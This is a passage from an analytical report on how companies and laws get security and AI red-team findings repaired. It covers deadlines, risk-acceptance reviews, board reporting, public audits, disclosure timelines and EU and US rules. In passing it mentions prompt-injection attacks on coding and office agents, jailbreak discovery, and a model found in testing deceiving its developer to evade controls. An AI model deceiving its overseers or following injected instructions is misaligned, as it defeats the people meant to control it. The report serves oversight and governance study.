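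A written plan lists each unfixed finding with its next step and a date. The best evidence that such dates matter comes from ordinary software. Bitsight found in 2024 that US federal civilian agencies, which are required to meet CISA's repair deadlines, were 56% more likely to meet them than other organisations. Agencies differ from companies in other ways, so the requirement may not explain the whole difference.

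Anthropic publishes safety goals with deadlines in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. The goal was demanding, and Anthropic had been only moderately confident of reaching it. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and because the goal was to find flaws, meeting it creates more repair work.

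In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days later than the three-month interval in its policy allowed. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that more time would prevent rushed, poor-quality tests. That may well be right, but if a company responds to missed repair dates by doubling the time allowed, its record improves while its flaws stay open longer. A plan should keep the original date beside the new one so that readers can see how far the date has moved.

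An expiry date makes risk acceptance temporary. When the date passes, the finding returns to the open list with a deadline, unless the owner reviews the reasons again and signs. If the support company accepts 70 minor findings for six months at a time and spends ten minutes on each review, the reviews take about 23 hours a year. They can become a formality if the owner renews all 70 in one sitting. Requiring the owner to write a new sentence for each finding on why the original reason still holds makes that harder.

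An expiry date on the decision to leave out login wouldn't have been enough for Ray. Anyscale had an obvious occasion to reconsider it when Oligo reported attacks in March 2024, but it kept login out of the default settings. A review only helps if the reviewer is willing to change the decision, which is more likely if the reviewer is not the person who first signed it.

The last internal way to get findings fixed is to report to the board. Directors can't judge 80 technical findings, but they can ask why a serious one is six months overdue. They need to know the age of the oldest overdue finding, how often someone extended a deadline, and how many findings are overdue, including those still open. The on-time rate among closed findings, which executives may now rely on, would hide most of this.

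Anthropic's executives normally approve its Risk Reports and then send them to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks. Outside approval is most useful here because a company under competitive pressure can use that argument to justify almost anything. The policy doesn't require the board to see a list of individual unfixed findings.

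### Naming companies in public

Outsiders can pressure a company by publishing its flaws. The best-known measurement of this effect involves software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph.

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit that named the three companies whose gender classification products it covered: IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. They tested the products on 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified the gender of at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

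Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after the three companies released new versions. They also tested products from two companies that the first audit hadn't covered.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
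| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The named companies cut their errors for this group by 18 to 30 percentage points, while the other two, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates about as high as the named companies' had been. This is strong evidence that the named companies acted on the audit, but weaker evidence about how much of the improvement came from the publicity. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may also have been improving, from a worse starting point. The sample of five companies is also small.

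*Saving Face* (2020) used a different set of photos and several face-analysis tasks. Companies audited earlier again showed smaller disparities between groups. But Amazon and Microsoft did best on guessing sex, the task on which both had faced public audits and released updates. *Saving Face* warns that audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks they are publicly tested on. If a newspaper described the refund flaw, the support company would probably fix it quickly and leave the assistant's other tools unchanged.

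Exposure can also lead a company to withdraw a feature. Twitter used an algorithm to crop photos for previews. Independent researchers and Twitter's own team found that it favoured white faces, and Twitter stopped using it for most previews, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). Twitter lost little by withdrawing it, because users could see the whole picture instead. A company whose main product depended on the faulty model would find withdrawal much harder.

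### Disclosure deadlines

A disclosure deadline lets a company predict when a flaw will become public. A researcher reports the flaw privately and sets a date for publishing it, whether or not the company has fixed it by then. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the company releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, to give users time to install the fix.

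Project Zero's own figures suggest that companies take the deadline seriously. By early 2022, vendors had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it reported from 2019 to 2021. The average repair time fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. An AI company with the same deadline might do worse, because these vendors include some of the richest software companies in the world and the flaws were conventional ones that engineers could correct in code.

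Ashish Arora and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2010, using public records of when flaws became known and when vendors released patches. At any given moment, a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one once the flaw was public.

Deadlines work less well for a weakness that nobody knows how to remove, like the one in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. A researcher who reports one can reasonably expect a partial mitigation and a warning to users by the deadline, but not a complete fix.

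A single deadline also isn't enough when an AI flaw affects many companies. A prompt that defeats one company's model often defeats others', and one model may be inside thousands of products. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published in March 2025 by Shayne Longpre and more than 30 co-authors, proposed standard flaw reports, rules of conduct for researchers, and disclosure programmes that cover more than security flaws. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to every developer and other party that the flaw might affect.

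Under this scheme, Guan could have reported his attack on GitHub agents once, and makers of similar agents would have received the report along with Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Such a system could also stop a vendor from quietly closing a report, because other recipients would know about it. The paper is a proposal, so it doesn't measure whether wider reporting leads to more repairs. A hub that forwards every weak report to 50 developers could lengthen their queues, so somebody would have to check reports before sending them on.

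### What the law requires once a flaw is known

Laws that require testing don't necessarily require repair. The table lists the main duties each text imposes once a company knows about a flaw or an incident, and the text's status in December 2026.

| Text | What the company must do | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" | In force; the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |
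| EU code of practice for those models | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable; report serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In use, but voluntary |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Reporting in force since 11 September 2026; repair duties from 11 December 2027 |
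| California SB 53 | Follow its own published safety framework; report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo annual audits | Every year | Audits start in 2028 |

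Most of the reporting duties apply to incidents, and a red-team finding rarely counts as one. California's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI therefore probably would not have had to report the deception its tests found in GPT-6.1 Astra, however serious it was.

The EU's code of practice comes closest to a release gate. Companies that sign it agree to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take further measures, which can include withdrawing the model, and assess it again before going ahead. They must also assign responsibility for these risks and provide enough money, staff and computing power to manage them. But each company decides which risks are acceptable, within a framework it wrote.

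The AI Act also directly requires providers to repair "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. This duty won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it wouldn't cover an ordinary support assistant.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to ordinary software as well as AI. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*. The manufacturer must also tell affected users; in Guan's case, none of the three vendors issued a public advisory. The duty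 covers products already on the market and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, the Act requires a flaw to be reported only when there is reliable evidence that someone maliciously exploited it without the system owner's permission. PromptArmor used its own documents to attack Claude Cowork, so its demonstration alone wouldn't have triggered a report. The attacks on Ray would have come closer to meeting that test if the Act had applied in 2024. Anyscale's view that the missing login was intentional might not have mattered, because the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that can be exploited, whether or not the designer intended it.

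The reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that exploitation has happened. Poor monitoring of AI components can therefore postpone the duty to report, perhaps indefinitely. The law also excludes software used only through a browser, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. The support assistant is therefore probably exempt.

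From December 2027, the same Act will also require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay, normally for at least five years, and will bar them from placing products on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The ban is a legally required release gate for a large part of the software industry. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component will also have to report it to whoever maintains that component, a modest version of what Longpre and his co-authors proposed. Prompt injection will be hard to fit into these rules, since every product built on a language model is vulnerable to it to some degree. Regulators will have to decide when such a weakness counts as "exploitable", and a strict reading would keep many AI agents off the market.

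The American laws mostly require developers to follow the policies they write for themselves. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. GovAI notes that voluntary policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for these laws. However, Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't automatically enforceable in California.

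New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law much closer to California's, with a shorter reporting time and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois's annual audits could show whether developers follow their plans. The outside review that Anthropic already commissions about once a year covers procedure, not substantive outcomes. If Illinois's audits work the same way, a developer could pass with serious findings unfixed, as long as it had handled them as its plan prescribes.

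These rules have little enforcement history. By December 2026, the Commission had held its powers over general-purpose models for four months, and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty had applied for three. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". According to Business Today, he wants regulators to be able to stop the training or deployment of a model that fails safety requirements. That power would go well beyond the duties to report incidents and follow a plan.

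### How these measures can backfire

A gate gives everyone involved in a launch a reason to prefer an easy test. The contractor whose boss hinted that the blue team should win was under pressure even without a gate, and a gate would have added to it. Weakening a test or its results can be hard to notice. If a manager cuts a test from 300 attempts to 20, an attack with a 1% success rate will go undetected 82% of the time. Changing one likelihood score from 4 to 3 can also move a finding below the threshold.

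Companies can limit this by fixing the scope and number of attempts before testing starts, having testers report to someone who doesn't own the launch date, and recording who lowers a severity rating. Outside testers help only if they can risk displeasing the company. Anthropic's policy excludes external reviewers whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, and it lets the reviewers it does use publish their disagreements. But the policy requires an external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a Risk Report covers a model able to automate AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would have the same access as employees, so they could also see which tests a company decided not to run.

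Deadlines and public audits encourage superficial repair, because a company can satisfy both by fixing only what somebody will check. Anthropic's block on the one command in Guan's report is an example, and *Saving Face* suggests public audits have a similar effect. Removing the deadline wouldn't help, since engineers without one may do nothing. It would be better for the support company to pick 20 closed findings at random each year and have someone new attack them with different wording. If 4 of the 20 attacks worked, about a fifth of its closures would be unsound, although with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Even a rough figure would discourage engineers from closing findings early.

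Publishing a finding can help attackers. In a 2006 study using decoy machines, Arora and colleagues found that attacks jumped when a vendor revealed a secret flaw and patched it at the same time. The danger can be greater with AI because the published prompt may be the whole attack. It needs no programming, and it may work on several companies' products.

A private period before publication gives companies time to prepare, and researchers can describe a flaw without publishing the working prompt. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, companies report flaws to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so they can do so before the public knows. Keeping a flaw secret also doesn't protect people once attackers know about it. Many of Ray's users had no warning while attackers were taking over their clusters.

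The case for publishing depends mostly on what readers can do with the information. A warning about an exposed Ray cluster lets its owner close off access the same day. If a researcher published a prompt that got a model to help with biological weapons, ordinary users could do nothing about it, and only attackers would benefit. The researcher should send the prompt to every developer whose model it works on, then disclose that it exists and how long each developer took to respond.
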